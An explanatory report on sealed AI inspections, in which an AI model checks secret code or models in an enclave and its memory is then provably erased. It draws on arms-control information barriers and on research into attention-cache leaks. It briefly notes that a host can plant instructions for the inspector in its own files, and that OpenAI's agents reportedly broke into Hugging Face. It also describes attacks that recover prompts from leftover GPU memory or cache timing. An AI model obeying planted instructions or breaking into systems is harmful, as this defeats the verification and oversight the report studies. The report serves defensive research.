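# Sealed AI Inspection: Judging Secret Material and Proving the Inspector's Memory Was Erased

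## What a sealed AI inspection is and why forgetting matters

A sealed AI inspection is a way to check secret material without showing it to the party that asked for the check. An AI model reads the material in a closed place and gives a short answer from a list both sides agreed on beforehand. The two sides then erase the model's working memory and everything else there that touched the material. The idea borrows from arms control, computer security and the economics of trade secrets. So far it exists mostly as proposals and small prototypes.

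The *host* owns the secret material, which may be source code, an AI model or the records of what its computers did. The *inspecting party* wants to know whether the host follows some rule. Many papers call them the prover and the verifier. The *AI inspector* is the model that reads the material, together with the software around it. The *verdict* is the inspector's short answer. A *session* is one complete run, from loading the material to erasing the equipment.

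Rival states have the strongest reasons to want sealed inspections. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot check that others do the same. Checking would require access to models, data and code that no state wants a rival to steal. One of their example rules would require developers to test how far every frontier model widens access to weapons of mass destruction before deploying it at scale.

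Human inspectors are poorly suited to this job because they remember what they see. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) contrasts them with software, which programmers can write to keep and transmit only what the job requires, and which all parties can read down to the byte. An AI inspector is harder to check, because nobody can work out a large model's behaviour by reading its weights as they would a short program. But the parties can still control where the model runs, what it outputs and what remains afterwards.

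### One inspection, step by step

Suppose an agreement contains the testing rule above, and the host's evidence of compliance is in a private code repository with its test logs. The numbers in this example come from a working prototype that Rowstron built at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and described in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026).

1. The parties agree on the inspector (which model, which software) and on its limits. Rowstron's example settings are 40 questions per session, 50 requests to the host's files per question, and four permitted answers: true, false, unsure, error.
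2. The host fixes the material by giving the inspector a fingerprint of every file.
3. The inspector starts up in the closed place. In the prototype this is an enclave, a part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read, and the hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded. A room with no outside connection is another option.
4. The inspecting party sends its questions one at a time. The inspector opens files, reasons about them and returns one of the four words, with no explanation.
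5. The session ends and the parties erase what took part in it.

Cryptographers use zero-knowledge proofs for a related problem. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It works for exact mathematical statements, but deciding whether a repository really implements a required test takes reading and judgement, so Rowstron turned to a language model.

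A language model consists of *weights*, a very large set of numbers set during training. Answering a question does not change them. Whatever the model reads goes into its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, which the software can clear when the session ends. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on new examples, does change the weights, so a model fine-tuned on the host's code may retain traces of it. Rowstron's inspector only reads the material it inspects. Parties who wanted an inspector that knew more about the host's systems might fine-tune one, but they would then have to destroy its weights as well as clear its context window.

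The fingerprint in step 2 is a *hash*. The prototype uses SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. To make a *digital signature*, the owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The prototype's host hashes each file, puts the hashes in a list, hashes the list and signs it. Whenever the inspector opens a file, it recomputes the hash and aborts the session if the result differs from the list. Both sides also keep a running hash of their exchange. Each new value is computed from the previous value, the latest request and the latest reply, so neither side can later alter a message without changing every value after it.

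### The three guarantees

When the session is over, the parties need three things to be true:

- **Integrity:** the agreed inspector ran, unaltered, on the material that the host gave it.
- **Confinement:** only the verdict left the closed place.
- **Erasure:** nothing that read the material survives.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google (2025) arrived at a similar set of requirements in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. They want a model to act as the trusted third party between people who will not show each other their data. They ask for a model that retains nothing, fixed rules on what flows in and out, and a way to verify both. They say each of these was only partly achievable in January 2025. For instance, the enclaves on Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors had no mechanism to guarantee that nothing remained after a computation, so operators had to rely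 on outside isolation and on switching the machines off and on.

Integrity is mostly the inspecting party's concern. The hashes prove that the inspector read the files on the list, but not that the list is complete. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that declared models, data and code have the required properties from checking that no undeclared computing takes place, which requires other tools, such as sensors, interviews and intelligence work. A sealed inspection does only the first, so a host with a second, hidden repository can pass it without tampering with the inspection.

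Integrity also doesn't make the verdict right. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers reviewed the records and had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported. Rowstron's own test had better results. He took 21 computer science papers with public code, treated the code as private and had the inspector check five properties of each, with mismatched code as a control. The system distinguished the right code from the wrong code. However, the people who wrote those papers had no reason to fool an inspector, and a host under a treaty might. Rowstron concedes that he cannot stop a host from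 planting instructions to the inspector in its own files, but he uses the running hash to keep a record of them.

Confinement protects the host by limiting how much information can leave. With four possible answers, each reply carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 40 replies carry at most 80 bits, far too little to copy out a repository or a set of weights. But even a single answer can be valuable. If a rival programme had learned during the Second World War only that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction, it could have stopped pursuing dead ends. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue against schemes that reveal only selected facts.

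The inspecting party can have secrets too. Harack points out that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and that a host who has seen the questions can prepare models that pass the test but violate its intent. In that case, the test also needs to be erased from the host's machines.

Wiping the inspector's memory erases the secret material only from the machine that is wiped. If any of the material has already left that machine, even a flawless wipe will not remove that copy, and even the most rigorous test of the wiped memory will not reveal that it exists. The prototype can run a small model entirely inside the enclave, or it can send the inspector's requests, which include pieces of the host's code, to a large commercial model elsewhere. Rowstron calls the second mode a large compromise that is often necessary for good answers. Wiping the enclave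 after such a session does not remove what the model's provider received. The prototype also gives the inspecting party a full log of the inspector's reasoning, encrypted so that only the host can open it, and this log also survives any wipe.

Confinement during a session doesn't depend on erasure afterward, but a session that confined everything can still fail if someone later carries away a disk that nobody erased. The parties have to block every route out before the material goes in, and keep evidence that the routes stayed blocked, because no later test of the equipment can show that they did.

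### Why provable forgetting is worth something

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay for it after seeing it. Stephenson and colleagues illustrate this with John Harrison, the clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea and who, they say, waited forty years for his full reward and needed George III's help to get it. Once Harrison had shown officials his chronometer, he could not make them forget it, so he had nothing left to bargain with.

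In their model, a seller has an invention worth ω, a number between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. Alone, the seller can earn α₀ω from it, where α₀ is a fraction. A buyer could earn the full ω but can also take for free whatever part the seller discloses. So the seller discloses nothing and earns α₀ω, and the buyer gets zero.

Now let each side send a program into an enclave. The seller's program shows the invention to the buyer's program, and the two bargain. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller. If either walks away, the enclave deletes the session. Trade creates an extra (1 − α₀)ω, the programs split it evenly, and the seller ends up with

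α₀ω + ½(1 − α₀)ω = ½(1 + α₀)ω.

For an invention worth 0.8 and α₀ = 0.5, the seller gets 0.6 instead of 0.4 and the buyer gets 0.2 instead of nothing. The paper's main theorem is that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium. This result depends on deletion, because if the buyer's program could keep what it had read without a purchase, the buyer would have the invention for free and the seller would go back to showing nothing.

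The theorem holds only for secrets up to a certain value, which the paper calls Φ. The seller splits the secret among enclaves from several providers so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer cannot. Let p be the chance that a breach of one enclave comes to light and C the penalty. Then k colluding providers escape notice with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and share ω between them, and collusion does not pay as long as

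ω ≤ Φ = k · C · (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

(An intermediate line in the paper gives the detection probability as pᵏ, but only the final formula fits the argument.) If half of all breaches are detected, one provider can safely hold a secret worth C, and a group of three can hold one worth 21C. If only a tenth are detected, these limits fall to about 0.11C and 1.1C. The limits therefore depend heavily on p, and on someone being able to impose C. Stephenson and colleagues also write in their limitations, "We assume TEEs are fully secure" (a TEE, or trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave). Harack would not accept that assumption where great powers are involved. He thinks present enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but that betting on them against a determined United States or China is possibly foolhardy.

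In an inspection, unlike this sale, the inspecting party never receives the secret, whatever the verdict, so the inspector's memory of it has to be deleted every time. The host's incentives are otherwise the same as the seller's. A host who expects the inspector to remember will show as little as the agreement allows, and the verdict will be based on less evidence.

Schlegel and Sun (2025) in *Conditional Recall* study forgetting more generally through an imaginary pill that makes a person forget chosen things. In one of their games, which they credit to Wei Dai, a seller earns more by forgetting. The same customer comes to a shop on two days and wants one unit each day. The seller does not know the customer's valuation v, which is the same on both days and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

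A seller who remembers the first day's purchase will use it against the customer on the second. In equilibrium the price on the first day is 0.3. If the customer buys, the seller infers a high valuation and charges 0.6 the next day; if not, the price stays at 0.3. Anticipating this, the customer buys on the first day only if their valuation v is at least 0.6. (Customers with v between 0.3 and 0.6 gain the same either way, and in this equilibrium they wait.) A seller who forgets charges 0.5 on both days, so the customer gains nothing by waiting.

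| Customer's valuation | Chance | Two-day revenue, seller remembers | Two-day revenue, seller forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| below 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.45** | **0.50** |

The averages match the paper's, although its printed sum for the seller who remembers swaps two of the probabilities. The paper does not calculate the customer's average gain, which falls from 0.325 to 0.25 when the seller forgets. Forgetting benefits the party who can promise it, but not necessarily the other party.

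The seller profits only because the customer knows that the seller forgets. In Schlegel and Sun's formal definition, the other players see a player take the pill. If the seller took it in private, the customer would be as wary as before. Schlegel and Sun's example closest to an inspection involves two hostile states that each send a general to tour the other's bases before they negotiate. Neither would open its bases unless it knew that the visiting general would forget them. People cannot prove that they have forgotten, and software may hold a hidden copy, so Schlegel and Sun look to technology such as enclaves to make a promise to forget believable.

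### Practice in December 2026

Prototypes of the technology exist, including Rowstron's and one described by Harack, in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed that organisations can inspect each other's code and then run it on data that each keeps private. Stronger arrangements are still proposals. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies on their list "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the judgement of Brundage and colleagues that the highest levels of audit assurance are not yet feasible. Meanwhile, leading AI companies promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These evaluators are people, and the companies protect their secrets from them by limiting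 access and redacting findings. Anthropic gave six staff members of the nonprofit METR company hardware and office space but kept customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture off limits, and it can require narrow redactions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed up four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, accepts that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence behind its conclusions, according to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual property. The two companies' talks with evaluators also covered a ban on reviewing one company's models while working with another (Infobae, *OpenAI y Anthropic serán investigados por prácticas internas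 de privacidad y seguridad*, 2026, relaying Reuters), which makes sense only if reviewers remember what they have seen.

The United States and China have so far announced no common rule on AI models that a sealed inspection could check. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' wording. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reported remarks did not mention inspections. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by the Chinese account,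 promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. At the summit there, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

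## Everything that remembers an inspection

### Who keeps the machines

Whoever has the computers after a session can search them at leisure, so the other party is the one that needs proof of erasure.

If the inspecting party brings its own computers to the host's site, runs the inspector on them and takes them home, it leaves with any data from the host's files that remains in the machines, as well as a verdict of at most 80 bits. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, notes that inspectors who may take hardware away have practically unlimited time to examine it. The paper is discussing inspectors who search for parts that a host has hidden in its servers, but a laboratory could spend just as long searching for leftover data.

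Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, also from MIRI, rules this arrangement out. It describes a design for checking the AI data centres of rival states in which the host owns the hardware and its confidential data never leaves the site, even encrypted. The inspecting party receives signed hashes and an answer in an agreed format. Rowstron's prototype would break the rule against data leaving the site, because the inspecting party takes home the encrypted log of the inspector's reasoning, and anyone who later stole the host's key could read it.

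If the host keeps the machines, the inspecting party risks revealing how it inspects. In Rowstron's prototype, every request the inspector makes goes through the host's software, which logs it. With 40 questions and 50 requests per question, the log could have up to 2,000 entries showing which files the inspector opened and what it searched for. The encrypted log, which the host can open, also records every question and the reasons for every answer. Rowstron wants the host to have these records in case of a lawsuit, but they could also help it prepare for the next inspection, which is the danger Harack saw in revealing test questions.

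The inspecting party may also leave weights behind, if it has trained its own inspector to recognise, say, disguised training runs. Using an open-weight model, which anybody can download, would remove that worry. Shumailov and colleagues expect parties that use enclaves to move toward open models anyway, because fully checking what an enclave is running requires everyone to see the code and the model. But they also warn that people can test inputs against an open model offline until they find some that fool it. An inspecting party that uses an open model therefore has more reason to keep its questions secret.

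Shumailov and colleagues write that no standard exists for who should run such a model, and they suggest a neutral operator whom all participants trust, bound by agreements on data handling, access and disputes. At a neutral site, the host's files and the inspecting party's questions sit in a building that neither party controls, so both need proof that the inspector's memory was erased. Each has to worry about the operator, and about the other party getting to the machines through the operator.

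### How small the secret is

In the running example, the inspector reads 100,000 tokens of the host's files during the session and answers up to 40 questions about them. A token is a short piece of text, about four characters on average, so the files come to about 400 KB.

The model turns this text into something much larger. For each token it reads, it computes two sets of numbers at every one of its layers: *keys*, which it uses later to find the tokens that matter for the next word, and *values*, which hold the information it takes from them. It stores both so that it does not have to process the whole text again for every word it writes. This store is the *attention cache*, or KV cache, and it normally sits in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. Its size per token is

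2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value.

The 2 stands for keys and values. Each layer has several key-value heads working in parallel, and the head size is how many numbers each of them stores per key or value. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, which are the dimensions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, this gives

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token,

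or about 33 GB for 100,000 tokens. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and is otherwise the same in these respects, so 10,000 tokens should take 1.3 GB. *Jenga* (2025), a paper on managing this memory, gives approximately 1.2 GB, and the gap is about the difference between decimal and binary gigabytes. The formula doesn't fit every model. DeepSeek's models, for instance, compress their keys and values and need less.

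The cache is about 80,000 times as large as the text it came from, but an attacker needs only a small part of it to recover the text. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Shadow in the Cache* that the cache of any single layer can be enough. In the example, one layer's cache is about 410 MB, and leaving it in memory after clearing the other 79 layers might expose the whole text.

They tested this on seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 conversations between people and chatbots. When the attacker had the same model and had studied how its cache behaves, the recovered text scored at least 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the original, whether the cache came from the first, middle or last layer. When the target was a fine-tuned model and the attacker had only the public base model, the scores for those layers were 0.89, 0.26 and 0.76. When the attacker had an unrelated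 model, they fell below 0.1. If the inspecting party used a secret model, leftovers would therefore be harder to read, but in a sealed inspection both sides normally know which model ran. The conversations were much shorter than a code repository, so the results don't show how well the method would work on 100,000 tokens.

Someone hiding a copy on purpose would save the text rather than the cache, because the text is only 400 KB. Storing it as 17-bit token numbers would reduce it to about 210 KB, and ordinary compression would shrink it further. The inspecting party's 40 secret questions, at 50 words each, take up only about 12 KB.

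A wipe can easily miss that much. In *Memory Wipes*, an Amodo Design post about overwriting the memory of Nvidia servers, samdorey expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, because the wiping program needs an operating system and drivers. That is a tiny fraction of the machine's memory, but 1 GiB could hold about 2,700 copies of the host's 400 KB secret. By samdorey's figure, a full rack has about 500 TB to overwrite, and the secret would fill less than a billionth of it. The percentage of memory erased is therefore a poor measure of safety. The parties need to know how many bytes remain and whether anybody could have put the secret there.

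### Where traces can stay

The table lists the places to check after the example session. "Power-off" means someone has pulled the plug and waited, since memory chips can hold their contents for seconds or even minutes without power.

| Place | What it may hold | Survives power-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | The host's files (400 KB), the 40 questions, the inspector's reasoning | No, unless software saved a copy |
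| Attention cache in GPU memory | About 33 GB, computed from the files and questions | No, but copies in a shared store do |
| Main memory and swap | Copies of the prompt and parts of the cache | Main memory no; swap yes, because it is on disk |
| Disks and logs | Requests, error reports, the inspector's notes | Yes |
| Search indexes | Passages from the files and numbers computed from them | Yes, if anyone saved them to disk |
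| Fine-tuned weights | Traces of the host's files, or the inspecting party's detection methods | In GPU memory no; saved files yes |
| Firmware and management controllers | Controller logs, and anything someone hid there | Yes |
| Network cards and switches | Recent traffic, settings, logs | Traffic buffers no; settings, saved logs and firmware yes |
| Sensor records | Hashes and times of traffic, recordings of radio or sound | Yes, once saved |
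| Human staff | Whatever they saw or heard | Yes |

A management controller is a small separate computer inside a server that lets operators control the server remotely. It keeps running on standby power when the server is off, so the parties have to unplug the server. *Swap* is disk space that the operating system uses when main memory runs short. As samdorey explains, the operating system chooses what to move there, so part of a prompt can end up on a disk even though no program saved it.

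The attention cache is the entry most likely to be stored in more places than the parties expect. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) describes a growing set of tools, including Nvidia's Dynamo, that move caches between GPUs, main memory, storage and the network so several machines can use them. Luo and colleagues report that operators almost always store and send these caches unencrypted, because encrypting so much data would slow the service down. For the same reason, services that run models in enclaves often deliberately place the cache outside the enclave.

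Search indexes and saved notes have a similar problem, because software copies text into them and a later deletion may miss the copies. For example, mem0 is an open-source tool that gives AI agents long-term memory. When it deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table, according to a reading of its code in *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026).

Sensors create a different problem, because the parties install them to keep a record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures, hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the host can later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The inspecting party sees only hashes, but the host needs the original traffic to answer a later challenge, and in Cankaya's design it stores that traffic in plain text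 for as long as the checks require. If the inspecting party's questions passed through such a gateway, one rule would require the host to keep them and another would require it to erase them. Hashes can also reveal short messages. Anyone who sees the hash of a one-word verdict can hash all four permitted words and see which one matches, unless the sender has mixed in random data.

Cankaya's other sensors monitor the host's servers for suspicious radio or sound signals and send the inspecting party only an alarm. But the inspecting party owns these sensors, and the host should want to know whether they also store what they pick up before anyone takes them out of the host's building for repair.

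The parties cannot erase the staff's memories, so they have to limit what people see and what they can carry. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and suggests that a host could insist on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another. MIRI's list of ways around an air gap includes smuggling a flash drive in and out, and undeclared hard drives that a host has hidden inside a server. A scheduled wipe would miss those drives, and somebody would have to open the machine to find them.

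### Leftovers that nobody intended

Data has also stayed behind on ordinary machines without anyone trying to keep it. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) reported in *LeftoverLocals* that on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, one program could read data that another had left in *local memory*, a small, fast memory inside the chip. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 MB each time it ran a piece of work, which added up to 181 MB over one question to a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. That was enough to reconstruct the chatbot's answer to another user with high precision, and the user had very little chance of noticing.

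A sealed inspector answers in one word, but it reasons at length first and may quote the host's files, and that reasoning would pass through the same memory. However, the listening program in this attack ran on the same machine as the chatbot and collected leftover data throughout the conversation. Someone who got the machine only after the session would find at most what the last piece of work had left, so using a computer that runs nothing else during the session avoids most of the danger.

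By 1 February 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips and apparently some older devices, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked. Qualcomm had a firmware patch for some devices. AMD's GPUs were still affected, and the company was looking into remedies. Google had found that some of Imagination's GPUs leaked, and Imagination had released a fix in December 2023. Nvidia and Arm said their products were not affected. Sorensen and Khlaaf think Nvidia may have learned from earlier research, which had found leaks between programs on its GPUs.

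Until a fix arrived, programmers could make their own software overwrite local memory before it finished. Sorensen and Khlaaf warn that this may not work. A compiler, the tool that translates a programmer's code for the chip, may remove the overwriting instructions because nothing uses that memory afterwards. Few tools exist for checking the finished GPU program, so two parties could both find the erasure step in an inspector's source code and still run a program without it.

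Shared attention caches have leaked as well. Many servers keep a finished request's cache in GPU memory so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again if a later request begins with it. The later request is then served sooner, and its sender can notice. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used this effect to recover other people's prompts with only an ordinary user's access. On a Llama2-13B model running on an Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, they recovered all or part of the user's input in 99% of cases when they knew the template around it, and the template in 98% of cases when they knew the input. With no background knowledge, they succeeded in 95% of cases. These were simulations of a busy service, and the attack works only when enough requests compete for the GPU's memory. Wu and colleagues reported the problem to the developers of SGLang,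 the serving software they had attacked, and to OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic. By the time they published, ByteDance had acknowledged the problem and they were discussing it with SGLang's developers.

Luo and colleagues doubt that attacks of this kind still work well, because current software typically stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, and an attacker would have to guess a whole block at once. This makes it very hard to rebuild an unknown text, but an attacker can still check a guess. In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave an observer a list of candidate prompts and only the response times of the observer's own requests. The observer identified another user's prompt with 93% accuracy. A host with a shortlist of questions the inspecting party might have asked could do the same if the cache were still there.

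The users in this test had a defence switched on. The serving software vLLM lets each request carry a secret value, or *salt*, so that only requests with the same salt can share a cache. This works inside one machine, but when vLLM passes the cache to a store shared by several machines, the label on the stored data leaves out the salt. Song and colleagues read the code of three separately developed connectors to such stores and found the same omission in all of them. The store also persists after the machines that write to it are gone, so wiping the inspector's computer does not remove a cache left there.

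A leftover cache can also make a later answer wrong. Song and colleagues ran two versions of one model, each with its own *adapter*, a small set of fine-tuned weights added to the shared base model. The store's labels also left out the adapter, so one version used a cache the other had computed, and its accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.64. The software reported no error. If an inspecting party ran differently fine-tuned inspectors on machines with a shared store, one session could distort the verdict of the next even if nobody tampered with either.

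Song and colleagues wrote a repair for vLLM and SGLang that puts the missing details into the label, and they found that it changed the delay by at most 0.34 milliseconds. *CachePrune* (2026) describes a simpler defence, which is to turn sharing off or allow it only within one user's session. A commercial service that does this loses much of the speed and memory savings that caching provides. A sealed inspection has a single user, so it loses little by disconnecting the shared store. The inspector should keep its cache within the session, or it might have to process the 100,000 tokens again for each of the 40 questions, 4 million tokens in all. The 33 GB cache would then stay in GPU memory until the last answer.

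## Choosing machines that neither side has to trust alone

Whoever supplies the computers that run the inspector can tamper with them first. A host could rig a machine to answer "true" whatever the files contain, and an inspecting party could rig one to store the files or send them out. In arms control, *certification* is the host's check that the equipment cannot release the host's secrets, and *authentication* is the inspecting party's check that the results are genuine. Either check is fairly easy alone. Doing both on one machine is hard because each side wants to be the last to examine it in private, as *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out.

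| Arrangement | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Host supplies the machines | No foreign equipment touches the secrets | The verdict comes from a machine the host could have rigged |
| Inspecting party supplies them | It knows what it built | The host's secrets pass through foreign equipment, which then can't go home |
| Both sides build them together | Both know the design | One side still has the finished machine last |
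| Several identical units, one picked at random for use and another taken apart | Rigging a unit becomes a gamble | Fails if the laboratory can't recognise a rigged unit |
| One cluster per party, outputs compared | Each side relies on its own machines | Fails if the clusters share a flaw |

### Measuring a warhead without seeing the result

Nuclear arms controllers have worked on this problem since the 1980s. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues note in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* that inspectors under the START and New START treaties used radiation detectors to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, but never measured a warhead. A treaty that limited warheads themselves might require such measurements, but a warhead's gamma rays reveal details of its design.

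The proposed solution is an *information barrier*. *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) defines it as the hardware, software and procedures that separate a classified measuring system from an unclassified display. The detector records the warhead's full spectrum, a computer behind the barrier analyses it, and the inspectors get a pass or a fail. A sealed AI inspection has the same layout, with a language model in place of the detector.

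Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York proposed one such system in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (1988) and built a prototype in the early 1990s. Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001), in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, describe a single custom circuit board built around an 80186, a processor whose full specification was open to inspection. The board had no operating system, and its only memory was on four removable cards:

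- a program card, which the board could not modify;
- a security card from the inspecting party, with a short check code for every word of the program;
- a template card, with reference data that the host controlled;
- a working card, which lost its contents without power.

The board compared each word of the program with its check code before running it, and stopped if they didn't match. The codes had at most 8 bits for each 16-bit word, so on average at least 256 different words would share a code. A careful forger might therefore have found a substitute. Vanier and colleagues also wanted the two sides to compile the program separately and compare the results byte by byte.

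American teams used CIVET on warheads and warhead components in government exercises, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999). Russian experts who later studied the design liked its simple hardware and lack of an operating system. But they noted that its software included commercial libraries for which they had no description, so they could not check all the code even on such a small board.

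Sandia National Laboratories finished its Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS, in 2001. TRIS compares a warhead component with a *template*, an earlier measurement of an item of the same type. The software reduces each spectrum to 17 numbers, scores the difference from the template, and passes the item if the score is below 4 (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, 2001).

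TRIS has two physically identical processing units in a welded steel case. The "red" unit handles the secret spectrum, and the "black" unit handles the keypad and display. A steel plate about a centimetre thick separates them, and they communicate by light through pinholes in it. Once the measurement starts, only whole-number codes cross the plate, and the black unit shows a fixed message for each code. A fault in one unit alone should therefore not put the spectrum on the display.

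Sandia's engineers also replaced the spectrum analyser's backup battery with a resistor, so that the analyser would lose its stored data when the power was cut. The host and the inspecting party each supplied a random number, and the red unit combined the two into the key that signs the templates. Neither side could work out the key alone, and it existed only in memory that is erased when the power goes off.

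Under the INF and START treaties, inspectors had brought their own radiation equipment. Seager and colleagues gave priority to protecting warhead designs, and concluded that the host had to supply TRIS. The inspectors would then check the host's machine with a ten-minute scan of its case, which would reveal holes and identify the unit by the random crystal pattern in its welds. They would also enter a key of their choice, have each processor hash its own firmware with it, and compare the result with that of an identical unit they knew to be good. A rigged processor with spare memory could pass this second check by keeping a clean copy of the firmware and hashing that instead.

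Sandia found some weaknesses itself. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* reports that the first version's analyser sat outside the protected case, and that one chip inside held data that the software check did not cover. Sandia completed a second version in 2011 and has since designed a third. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* describes this design, which keeps the red and black sides.

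Engineers at the Russian weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk and a Sandia colleague raised a more basic difficulty in *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007). They worried about a *hidden switch*, which makes a machine give correct answers in tests and false ones in use. They thought that reviewers with complete documentation would find one in software, but they were not confident about hardware, because documents don't show what is actually in the silicon of a particular chip, and nobody could quickly check whether the chip matches them. In the worst case, every component could contain part of a "shadow processor" that alters the results.

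Since they could not rule out the switch, they tried to stop anyone from flipping it. Their processor would sit in a shielded case, with sensors that erase its memory if they detect an intrusion or a signal. They rejected the type of commercial board used in TRIS because it needs an operating system and has wiring in hidden layers. They could be this strict because the task needed only about 100 million arithmetic operations per second.

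Shielding doesn't help when the signal that triggers a false result arrives with the evidence. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a radioactive label on the inspected object.

In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020), Glaser, Barak and colleagues at Princeton and Harvard used a 6502, a processor from the 1970s with a few thousand transistors. Its designers could not have had this inspection in mind. The team stored the secret template on a punched card, so that it would exist electronically only in volatile memory while the machine was on.

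The template has 12 numbers of 24 bits each, or 288 bits. The host adds 208 bits of its own choosing, and the card ends with a 16-bit checksum, for a total of 512 bits. When the machine reads the card, it displays a hash of the contents, which the inspectors write down and compare at every later visit. The host's bits prevent the inspectors from finding the 12 numbers by testing guesses against the hash. To reveal part of the template, the host can lay a mask with holes over the card.

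The team measured a 4.5 kg ball of plutonium 100 times, for two to three minutes each time, and every result matched the template. This shows that the system accepts the right object. The team did not report trying to fool it with a substitute or a rigged processor.

### Who handles the machine last

Glaser and colleagues wrote that, by 2020, nobody had successfully authenticated an information barrier. They knew of one case in which American officials had certified a barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no way to check it.

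In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser explain why projects stall. Project teams usually conclude that the host will supply the barrier. This makes certification fairly easy but authentication extremely hard, because the inspectors have to check the host's machine in the host's building, perhaps with the host's tools.

The inspectors can't check the machine afterwards either, because equipment that has measured a classified object becomes classified itself. MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues called this irreversible in 1998. They wanted as many parts as possible to become unclassified again once the object was gone, though they were not sure that a whole system could. Proof of erasure would help the inspectors too, because if both sides knew that nothing secret remained in the machine, the host could let them take it apart after the verdict.

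Philippe and colleagues suggest reversing the usual roles, so that the inspecting party supplies a barrier that gives a one-bit answer. The host runs it inside a radio-proof box and commits to the result before releasing it. The host then keeps the barrier, may test it to destruction, and reveals the answer once satisfied that the barrier worked as claimed. This would suit a cheap, single-use device, but with an AI inspector, the inspecting party would give away a server after every session, along with any private weights and questions on it. A host who disliked the answer could also claim to have found a fault.

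MacArthur, Hauck and Thron propose joint development followed by random selection:

1. Both sides design the system together, and the host certifies several identical copies.
2. The inspecting party picks one copy for the inspection and at least one more to take home. The two sides seal the rest as spares.
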